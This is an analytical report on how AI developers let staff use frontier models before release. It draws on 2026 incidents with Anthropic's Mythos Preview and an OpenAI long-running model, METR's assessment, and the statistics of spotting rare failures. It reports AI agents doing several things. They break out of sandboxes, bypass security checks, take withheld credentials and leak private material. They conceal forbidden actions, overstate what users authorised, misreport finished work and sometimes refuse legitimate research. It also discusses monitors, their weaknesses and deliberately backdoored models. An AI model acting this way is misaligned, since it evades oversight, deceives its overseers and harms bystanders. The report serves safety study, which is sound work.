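# Employees as the first users of risky AI systems

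## What it means to let staff use an AI system first

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually let their own employees use a new model before anyone outside can. Employees write code with it, run experiments with it and report its faults, and at some point the company decides whether to give outsiders access, and which ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, says this period usually lasts weeks or months. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), says it lasted six months for OpenAI’s GPT-4.

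Letting staff use an AI system first is called internal deployment, which means making the system available for use only inside the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition and also specifies when deployment begins. It treats a system as in development until it is operational, meaning that it is "performing tasks, and generating value". A model that is only answering test questions is therefore not yet deployed, though it arguably is once it has fixed a bug for one engineer.

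Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object to the word "only" because it leaves out models that do sensitive work inside a company and are also sold outside it. They define internal deployment by the task instead. A model counts if it does AI research, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains the company's core infrastructure, regardless of who else has access to it. This is probably the better definition for questions of security, since a model can still harm the company's own systems after customers get access. But the definition needs "only" if staff use is to be judged as a first stage of release, because that stage ends when people outside the company get access.

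### Dogfooding

Software companies had the same habit decades earlier and called it dogfooding. The New Republic dates the first recorded use of the term to 1988, when the Microsoft executive Paul Maritz was running LAN Manager, a networking product with no customers, and emailed his team that they would have to eat their own dog food. The engineering leader Brian Valentine then set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the name stuck, according to Maritz's account in GeekWire.

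Dogfooding means that a company's staff use its own product for real work before customers do. It matters that the work is real. Microsoft gives the example of the team behind Exchange, its email server software, which moves all its own members onto a server that runs a recent build. If the build is bad, it causes trouble for the people who wrote it. *What is Dog Fooding, Fish Fooding a Product?* (Rickard, 2022) describes an even earlier step at Google, called "fishfood", in which a much smaller group uses a much rougher product.

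Dogfooding and internal deployment overlap a good deal, but dogfooding implies that staff are using what customers will later use, which may not be true of an internal AI system. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and that they can give internal systems permissions no customer's chatbot would get, such as the ability to launch training runs. Stix and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a company might keep a model inside for its whole working life, so that customers would never use it.

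### The stages around it

Companies often mention staff use alongside several other activities, including pre-deployment evaluation, which is a planned test of a model's abilities or behaviour before people use it for real work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, the company held an early version back from general staff use for 24 hours. During that time a small group had access while a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. One of them replayed a week of real coding requests from staff to see what the new model would do with them. This was close to staff use, except that nobody was waiting for the code. Staff use exposes a model to many routine situations and to some that no tester thought of, because the tasks come from real work rather than from questions a tester chose.

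Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. Insiders or outsiders can do it, at any stage. For example, employees are red-teaming when they try to trick the model into writing malware, but not when they use it to debug a script, even if the script goes badly wrong.

Trusted access is a stage in which selected outside organisations or people may use a model before the public. A public beta is wider, since anyone willing to use an unfinished product can join. In both, outsiders carry some of the risk, and the company loses some control over what people do with the model. In a staged release, a company widens access step by step, starting with staff, and makes a decision before each step.

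### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Mythos Preview is the best recent example because its developer Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published most of the dates. Anthropic's staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour check, which was new. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff begin as soon as evidence from training suggested that a version was ready.

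On 7 April, six weeks later, the company announced the model and said it would not make it generally available, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected partners could use it for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements first (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

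The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff had started. Anthropic released it together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, which was for partners only. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the only way to comply was to disable both models for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls at the end of June and global access to Fable 5 resumed. According to DW, OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so the trusted-access stage is not unique to Anthropic.

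Some outside pilot users and testers had early versions of Mythos Preview before the April announcement, so employees were not its only users for all six weeks. More importantly, the public received a different model, Fable 5, which came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and hand them to a weaker model. What employees learned in February and March came from using a model without those classifiers, and their needs differed from the public's. Some of it surely applies to Fable 5, but how much has to be judged case by case.

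### What staff are doing, and which staff

"Staff use" covers at least three activities, and with Mythos Preview all of them happened at once. Employees worked with the model. Anthropic also surveyed its technical staff on how much more productive the model made them than having no AI, and the average answer was about four times (a geometric mean, with a wide spread). Employees were also, in effect, under observation, because an automated system searched records of the model's behaviour in internal use for misconduct by the model, and those records came from employees' daily work.

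Employees also judged what the model could do. Anthropic asked 18 of them whether it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought so, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The company suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. Its main reason was the staff's daily use of the model, as weighed by the officer in charge of its safety policy. Anthropic itself calls reports from internal users "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

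An employee who uses an AI system first can have several roles, and it matters which one they are in because the roles can conflict. Someone whose output has quadrupled with the tool is not a neutral judge of whether the company should take it away. An employee who knows that a monitor reads the logs may put off their more unusual requests. Agreeing to use a tool at work also differs from agreeing to be part of an experiment, though the same login may count as both.

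Sources differ on which employees' use counts as dogfooding. Microsoft's blog notes that purists keep the word "dogfood" for a product team using its own product. Cook (2013) takes nearly the opposite view of consumer software, that it is dogfooded only when people outside development, such as those in sales and accounting, use it. Cook seems right about what one can learn, because the people who built a product know how it is meant to work and avoid its weak spots without noticing. People in accounting do not, although they share an employer, and probably much background knowledge, with the builders.

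Contractors may also be among the first users, and they may do the same work as employees on much less secure terms. Stix and colleagues expect a contractor's access to depend on the contract and the confidentiality agreement. They also point out that a company could limit a model to a few teams or to its leadership. Outsiders can't easily tell who has access. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are, which is a modest request. Without that information, "we tested it internally" could mean that twelve engineers used the model or that several thousand people did.

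### Why companies start with staff

Companies have traditionally let staff use a system first to get feedback quickly. Google (2014) explained that its employees use the company's own office tools for nearly everything, so it can try out a release on the whole company before launch. Colleagues give feedback quickly and in technical language, and they usually give permission to look at the logs. For an AI model, this feedback can arrive during training. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview at several points in response to what it had seen in internal use.

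Secrecy is another reason to let staff use a model first. Stix and colleagues argue that when rivals are close behind, a company gains by keeping its best model out of their reach. In distillation, for example, a competitor sends a model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts at this. Outsiders can't do it to a model that only staff can query. The model's existence is harder to hide. Fortune reported in March that Anthropic was testing Mythos, weeks before the announcement, and the report lowered the share prices of cybersecurity firms, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

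A company can also withdraw a model from its own staff with little disruption. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed, and later restored limited access. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had to switch off a product that it described as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Withdrawing a model from the public is possible, but it means apologies, broken services and angry customers, so a company will hesitate longer before doing it. Switching a model off does not undo what it has already done, whether its users were staff or the public.

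The remaining reason to let staff use a model early is that its work is valuable. A fourfold gain in productivity, even if only perceived, is a strong incentive. The model that OpenAI paused had earlier done mathematical work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, Tarre (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model's persistence over long periods both made such work possible and gave it more chances to do things nobody had authorised. If persistence is the source of both, it is hard to remove the hazard without losing the value.

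So internal use is a business use as well as a test, and it may continue whatever it reveals. An ordinary test has a result that would end it, but it is much less clear what result would end staff use of a model that does a large share of the company's work. Anthropic's decision against a general release of Mythos Preview concerned outsiders, and the company said it would keep monitoring what the model contributed to its own research. Still, OpenAI built new evaluations and closer monitoring before it restored access, and Anthropic retrained its model. These responses are reasonable, but one would expect the same from a company that had never seriously considered stopping, so an outsider cannot tell whether either company did.

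### Three questions to ask of it

Whether staff use is a sound first stage depends on whether it reveals the harms that matter, including those that would appear only among the public, whether it contains harm while people are still learning about the model, and whether it is fair to those exposed. Those exposed include both employees and bystanders. Bystanders are people or organisations that a system can harm although they never chose to use it.

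These are separate questions, because a staff phase can do very well on one and badly on another. For example, it can reveal a danger by failing to contain it. During internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview published an employee's technical material on a public web page, against that person's wishes. Anthropic learned something it had not known, but the material had already been made public.

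Tighter containment can make a phase less revealing. After its 24-hour check, Anthropic noted a tension between keeping access to a small group and giving the model as wide a variety of situations as it would meet in ordinary internal use. The check was well contained, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only after it was over. Some measures help with both containment and learning, most obviously good monitoring, which can uncover a problem and cut it short. But adding users or widening the range of their tasks increases the chances of harm as well as the chances to learn.

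A company could learn everything it needed and prevent any harm to outsiders, yet still be unfair to the people doing the testing, by giving the riskiest work to contractors who could not afford to refuse it. Fairness to staff, in turn, does not guarantee that the company will learn enough or protect outsiders. Even if every employee is a well-informed volunteer, free to stop at any time, they could use a model for months and never do with it what a lonely fourteen-year-old or a professional fraudster would do. And if the model is an agent, one that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, it may damage the website of a stranger, who is not covered by the volunteers' consent.

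## What staff use of frontier models has revealed

The strongest evidence that staff use reveals harms comes from two accounts published in 2026, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. Each company tested a new model before giving it to employees, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only after employees began using it. Although the companies were describing their own conduct, they disclosed more than they had to and gave enough detail to show what staff use contributed.

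### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI designed the model it paused, which produced the Erdős result, to work on a problem for very long periods without help. Earlier OpenAI models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the computing environment meant to limit what it can reach.

The example OpenAI describes most fully in its account of 20 July 2026 involves the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a new way to adjust the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the small model, and its results improved significantly. OpenAI had told it to post those results only on Slack, an office messaging service, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit their work publicly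 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. To do so, it spent an hour finding a weakness that let it get past restrictions designed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up on that step.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive world records cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. A faster way to train a tiny model is harmless, and the contest presumably benefited. If the material had been sensitive, however, closing the submission would have been too late to contain it.

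In OpenAI's other main example, the model was supposed to solve a problem but instead tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and openly stated in its comments to the user that this was the purpose. OpenAI concluded that judging one action at a time no longer works for such a model, because every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

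After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use and turned the observed failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, because it had found that its models got worse at this as a run went on. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines.

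OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. That is encouraging, but the replay used situations OpenAI already knew about, and the company didn't publish how many incidents or employees were involved. OpenAI also presents the episode as a success for its preferred approach, iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and learning from each one.

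The evidence about staff use in particular is limited, because neither incident was clearly part of an employee's everyday work. The public submission happened during an internal evaluation, and the attempt to obtain other systems' solutions also involved an evaluation system. The incidents do show that a persistent model, given real tools and many hours, will do things that shorter tests had not revealed. A company could learn some of this by running longer tests.

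### The 24-hour check on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's account separates testing from use more clearly, because the 24-hour check came immediately before general staff use. The check controlled whether staff could use the model through agentic tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It was meant to reduce the risk that a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers don't intend, would act against Anthropic from inside the company's systems.

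The team came from Anthropic's alignment, security and interpretability groups, the last of which studies the computations inside a model. In one of the dozen or so assessments, an automated auditor put the model through simulated situations to look for bad behaviour. In another, the team altered the model's internal state to suppress its awareness of being tested. Other assessments measured how well it could evade safeguards, whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down. The team also reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training and replayed the week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists tried to get it to steal the company's root cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation before lifting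 the block.

The team recommended going ahead. It found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and the model refused to help with the thefts even under pressure. The check also found warning signs. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it, and it sometimes misrepresented its work by claiming steps it had not completed or knowingly submitting incorrect proofs.

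The check found something, but not the behaviour that later worried the company most. Anthropic concluded that it had not tested the model hard enough in long agentic sessions, the setting that concerned it most. Its automated auditor has trouble faking very long sessions convincingly. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so finding them takes a large number of sessions, and a team with only one day tends to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic still thinks the check was worth doing and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on an earlier version and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

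### What daily use brought out

After the check, employees used the model widely. Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of Mythos Preview. Besides publishing an employee's technical material, the model once shut down everyone's similar evaluation jobs when a researcher had asked it to end only one, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several cases it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from it. In a few cases it did something forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic investigated and was fairly confident that the model had been using unwanted means to finish its assigned task rather than pursuing a hidden aim.

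Planned tests can also produce alarming results. The most vivid incident happened in a behavioural test, so it does not belong in this count. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sandbox. The model broke out and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so on public websites. A researcher also received an unexpected email from the model while eating a sandwich in a park.

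Anthropic also published rates, which are easy to misread because they are shares of different things.

| Behaviour, mostly in earlier versions | Reported rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to finish a task | Below 0.01% | Monitored completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% | Monitored completions |
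| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Below 0.0002% | Monitored completions |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Below 0.0002% | Monitored completions |
| Taking a forbidden action and then trying to conceal it | Below 0.001% | Interactions in internal testing |
| Clear cover-ups found by automated monitoring | Below one in a million | Claude Code transcripts |

A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them during one task. An employee could therefore still see occasional attempts to get around restrictions when the rate is "below 0.01%" of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, the attempts were spread evenly, and each task took 200 completions, about one task in fifty would include an attempt. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the real calculation, because the company did not publish the number of completions.

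The rates also depend on what the monitoring covered and recognised. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an earlier Claude model reads records of internal use afterwards, further steps filter out false alarms, and researchers review around 50 of the most concerning sessions a week. This covered most agentic use, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company later extended monitoring to most of the rest. The monitoring found several of the most serious incidents and some dishonesty that nobody had noticed.

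Employees usually check the model's work before relying on it. Anthropic counts this as a safeguard because employees know the model's usual mistakes, such as overclaiming research results. They complained informally that early versions refused legitimate research tasks and used so much jargon that even experts could not follow their writing. The most common complaint about the final version was that it kept pushing ahead with a task when it should have waited for a person, a milder form of the behaviour behind the serious incidents. An employer could have learned much of this from a survey, but a survey would probably have missed the dishonesty, because the users concerned had apparently not realised there was anything to report.

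Some outside partners also used early versions in a small pilot, which produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. The comparison is imperfect because the partners' tasks may have been safer and Anthropic may have seen less of what happened. But it suggests that giving people access reveals little without heavy use and someone reading the logs.

Later models have repeated the pattern. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had interpreted users' permissions too liberally during early internal use. In September, it reported that its monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This again occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Staff use therefore seems to be a dependable way to find this kind of fault, but it has been less successful at removing it, although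 the severe incidents of early 2026 did stop with the final version of Mythos Preview, as far as Anthropic could tell.

### Why real work exposes what tests miss

Testing an agent requires a simulated environment. This is easy to build for a short exchange, but a session lasting many hours needs files, colleagues' messages, running programs and plausible responses to whatever the agent does. Real work already includes all of these. Anthropic's automated audits could not simulate long sessions on networked computers well enough to show how serious the problem was.

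The check that included a replay of old staff requests still missed the worst behaviour, even though those requests were real tasks. One likely reason is that a recording cannot respond. When the new model does something the old one did not, somebody has to make up what happens next. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its own replays, in which it could not reconstruct the original situations perfectly and the model did not always misbehave again.

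In real workplaces, a task may also be impossible to complete as it was set up. Anthropic found that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or a bug stopped it from finishing. For instance, an employee might start it in an environment that was too restrictive, or forget to give it the right credentials. Test designers usually try to make the task possible, since otherwise they cannot measure whether the model can do it. Anthropic does run some deliberately impossible tasks, and on the coding ones Mythos Preview cheated less often than any of the company's earlier models. Those results were accurate but misleadingly reassuring, because they measured how readily the model cheated, while the danger came mainly from how much it could do on the rare occasions when it misbehaved, and from what staff had connected it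 to.

Employees increased that danger by trusting the model with more access and checking on it less often, because it was more reliable than its predecessors. In real use, supervision falls as people gain confidence. This may be one of the more important things a staff phase can reveal, since a planned test holds supervision fixed.

The volume of use also matters, because rare behaviour may not show up in a small number of uses. Weeks of work by a large staff give it more chances to appear than a day of tests can.

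Models may also recognise tests. Using methods that examine a model's internal state, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite. The company thinks this is low enough, alongside its other evidence, for the tests to remain informative. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) expresses more concern, arguing that test results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. Observing a model during real work avoids most of this problem because there is no test to recognise. The model could still wrongly suspect one, but the company would at least learn how it behaves in real use.

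None of these advantages requires the users to be employees. Customers also have outages, and far more of them. Starting with staff adds quicker feedback and easier access to the logs.

### An outside view of four companies

The broadest outside assessment of internal use is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, overlapping with the first three weeks of staff access to Mythos Preview.

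METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (what they were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected a deployment that robust to become substantially more plausible within months.

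METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), a summary for its supporters, describes behaviour much like what OpenAI and Anthropic had reported. When given hard tasks, agents "routinely" deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from the inside found weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. METR thought current models would find this monitoring very hard to defeat.

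This supports the companies' accounts but is only partly independent of them, because METR took its incidents from system cards and private company reports as well as from its own tests. Anything that both staff use and METR's tests missed would also be missing from METR's findings. METR does add evidence that the problem extends beyond one model or developer, and an assessment by people who did not build the systems.

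METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report, which is an improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR says its need for good working relationships with them affected how hard it pushed. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers can therefore give the main conclusion some weight, but they can't use the report to tell which company's staff phase was safest.

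### Successful detection or a failed gate?

A critic could argue from the same facts that the checks before staff use failed, and that the company is taking credit for finding faults it had missed. If employees discovered that a model would take credentials and shut down colleagues' work, then the company had already given a model with those faults access to its own systems.

Anthropic concedes that it was "not aware of the level of risk" from the early versions when it first deployed them internally, and that such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent". Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar behaviour, which raised some concern, but the company could not tell how far it would carry over to real use. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic also admits to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors created significant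 safety risks at this level of ability, but it says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

The critic is right that the gate failed, but detecting the faults during staff use still had value. No gate that Anthropic then had would have caught everything, and discovering the same faults among customers would have been worse. However, the company may have exposed more than it needed to in order to find them. It suspected that long agentic sessions were the main danger and knew that its audits imitated them poorly. It could have given staff the model with fewer permissions at first, or limited it to shorter tasks, and widened access as the monitoring results came in. That might have delayed some discoveries, but it would also have reduced the exposure needed to make them. Anthropic's account gives no strong reason why widespread use had to be the first step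 after a one-day check.

The case for learning from incidents is much stronger when the company can stop them partway. Anthropic's main monitoring system read records after the event, so it could find a leak but not prevent it, though other controls blocked some actions as they happened. OpenAI's rebuilt monitor can interrupt a session, which makes it a safeguard as well as a source of information, but the user can choose to continue after examining the alert.

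Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude from the Mythos case that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the "center of gravity" for control. They want more emphasis on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether to continue. This seems right given what the tests missed, but developers should not put less effort into testing before deployment as a result, since every later stage involves real exposure. OpenAI itself says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. A surprise that was manageable in February 2026 may therefore not be manageable with a later model.

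Some faults got past both the gate and the staff phase. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that outside evaluators, rather than its internal evaluations, had caught several recent incidents, including break-ins at outside organisations during security tests. One partner found Mythos 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then found that Fable 5, public since June, had used the same weakness. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The weakness was in the partner's environment, so employees working in Anthropic's own environment had little chance of coming across it.

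In an experiment described in the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave under conditions they considered plausible in real use, and their alignment assessment failed to detect the misbehaviour. Monitoring of internal use could recognise it when it occurred. But employees' work at the time did not involve the conditions that triggered it, so it would not have occurred however long they had used the model. It might have appeared as soon as someone introduced a new tool.

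## How much a small group of users can reveal

Few failures are as completely hidden from employees as the one that Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained into a model. More often, a failure can happen in ordinary work but rarely does. Whether staff see it then depends on how much they use the model, how many of them there are, and how closely they resemble its later users.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

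An exposure is one occasion on which a harm could occur, such as a conversation, an agent run or a person's week of use. Suppose every exposure has the same small chance p of causing a particular harm, and that exposures are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the outcome of another. The chance that n exposures all pass without the harm is then (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

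If each exposure has an independent probability p of causing a harm, the chance of not seeing that harm in n exposures is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so n must be at least about 3/p. At that 95% level, a harm that occurs once in a thousand exposures takes about 3,000 exposures to find, and one that occurs once in a million takes about 3 million.

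Doctors use the same calculation in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of the "rule of three", which they take from the statistician Hanley. Under this rule, if none of n patients suffered a complication, one can be 95% confident that its risk is at most 3/n. They applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been four in 1,000, or even 12 in 100. First-in-human drug trials have the same limitation because they usually enrol few volunteers.

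A small group of users can miss rare harms, and this problem is severe for AI companies because the public is so much larger than their staff. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each of them had one exposure a week, a harm that occurs once per million exposures would happen about 1,200 times a week. The table compares this with an imaginary staff of 3,000 people who each have 20 exposures per working day.

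| Rate of the harm | Exposures for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time the staff would need | Weekly cases among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Less than a day | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 working days | 12,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 working days | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | About 20 years | 12 |

On these assumptions, a staff phase would probably reveal anything that happens once in a million exposures within ten weeks. The chance would be about 83% after six weeks, the time between the first staff access to Mythos Preview and its announcement.

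The assumptions are generous, though, because the formula gives only the chance that a harm occurs, and somebody still has to notice it. If employees and monitors together recognise only one occurrence in four, the staff need four times as many exposures. Unrecorded use reveals very little. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models on platforms for collecting human feedback. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged ones. By the formula, 133 million exchanges should produce even a very rare failure, but somebody would have had to go back to the raw transcripts to find one among the flagged requests.

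A single sighting also gives only a very rough estimate of how common a failure is. If staff see a harm exactly once in 3 million exposures, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from roughly one in 120 million to one in 540,000. With 1.2 billion exposures a week, that range means anywhere from about ten cases a week to more than 2,000.

When staff have seen no incidents, the ceiling of 3/n is a deliberately pessimistic figure. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using it as an estimate, because it can lead to bad decisions when used in further calculations. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about similar events and being "candid" rather than "conservative".

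For example, suppose an earlier model misbehaved in some way once in 100,000 runs, and the company gives this record as much weight as 100,000 runs of the new model. After 300,000 clean runs of the new model, the combined record is one event in 400,000 runs. The rule of three alone gives a ceiling of one in 100,000. Over 100 million customer runs, the company would expect about 250 cases based on the combined record, but would plan for 1,000 if it mistook the ceiling for an estimate. Combining the records seems statistically sound, and it keeps a company from treating a short clean record as proof of safety when the previous model had a bad one. But it is hard to decide how much weight to give an old model's record. OpenAI's long-running model got past restrictions at which its predecessors had given up, so the predecessors' good record would have been misleading.

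### Counting runs and counting people

What counts as an exposure depends on where the harm comes from. Some failures arise in the model, such as deleting the wrong files, inventing a result or looking for a way around a restriction, and depend little on who assigned the task. For these failures, each agent run is an exposure. A few thousand employees can supply millions of runs, since one person can keep many agents working at once. This is probably why even limited internal use let OpenAI find failures that its evaluations had missed.

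Other harms depend on who the user is. An agreeable reply may be harmless to almost everyone but dangerous to somebody in a mental-health crisis, and another thousand chats with an engineer who is well will not reveal that danger. Finding such harms takes many different users, and a company has few employees. If one person in 10,000 is vulnerable in some particular way, a group needs about 30,000 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. A staff of 3,000 has a 26% chance. Among 1.2 billion users, there would be about 120,000 such people.

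Even when a failure is in the model, employees may not use it enough to reveal the failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which a model had reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review and found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts scanned. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident would take about 360 million transcripts, which needn't have come from staff.

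But this average is misleading, because the incidents happened during security exercises and most transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. The rate in such exercises must have been far higher, so a company that knew where to look could have found the problem with much less use. A harm that occurs once in a hundred million uses overall can occur once in a thousand in the situation that produces it. A staff phase therefore gains more from putting the model into varied situations than from repeating common ones.

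A company can also learn more from each exposure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may answer a query safely once and dangerously the next time. They call the probability that a query draws out the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. For n queries with different elicitation probabilities, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

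To find near misses, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability of every query in a small test set and take the ten highest. After a logarithmic transformation, the highest probabilities rise along a nearly straight line as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can fit a line to those ten and extend it to a much larger number of queries. In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous error because it would falsely reassure a company. Across all their settings for the riskiest single query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

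With this method, a staff phase could help forecast how a model will behave over 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as many queries as employees send. Long agent runs would be harder to handle, because each repetition needs the same environment again. The forecasts also require the test queries to resemble the later ones. They did in these experiments, because the same model generated both sets from the same instructions, but employees and customers don't send such similar queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a beta test can partly correct for such differences, though not for changes over time.

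### Repeated use by the same people

If 3,000 employees have 100 chats each, their 300,000 chats provide much less information than 300,000 chats by different people, because an employee tends to bring similar tasks, phrase requests in the same way and work in the same files. If one of their chats goes well, the others probably will too.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one person's chats are no more alike than chats by different people, and 1 if all of a person's chats turn out the same way. When each person has m chats, dividing the total number of chats by 1 + (m − 1)ρ gives the number of independent chats that would estimate the failure rate equally well. The resemblance multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by this divisor, because each chat contributes its own variance plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the other m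 − 1 chats by the same person.

With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 300,000 chats are worth about 27,500 independent chats. More use by the same people adds little. If each employee had 1,000 chats instead of 100, the company would have 3 million chats, worth about 29,700. One person can never contribute more than 1/ρ, here ten chats' worth, so 3,000 people can't exceed 30,000 however long the phase lasts. Spreading the original 300,000 chats over 6,000 people would raise their worth to about 50,800. Even the contractors' 133 million exchanges, some 2,660 per person, would be worth just under 500,000 at this correlation.

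The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. A failure that occurs almost at random, such as an occasional invented citation, will have a correlation near zero, so the raw count is about right. The correlation may be much higher when a particular tool or style of request triggers the failure.

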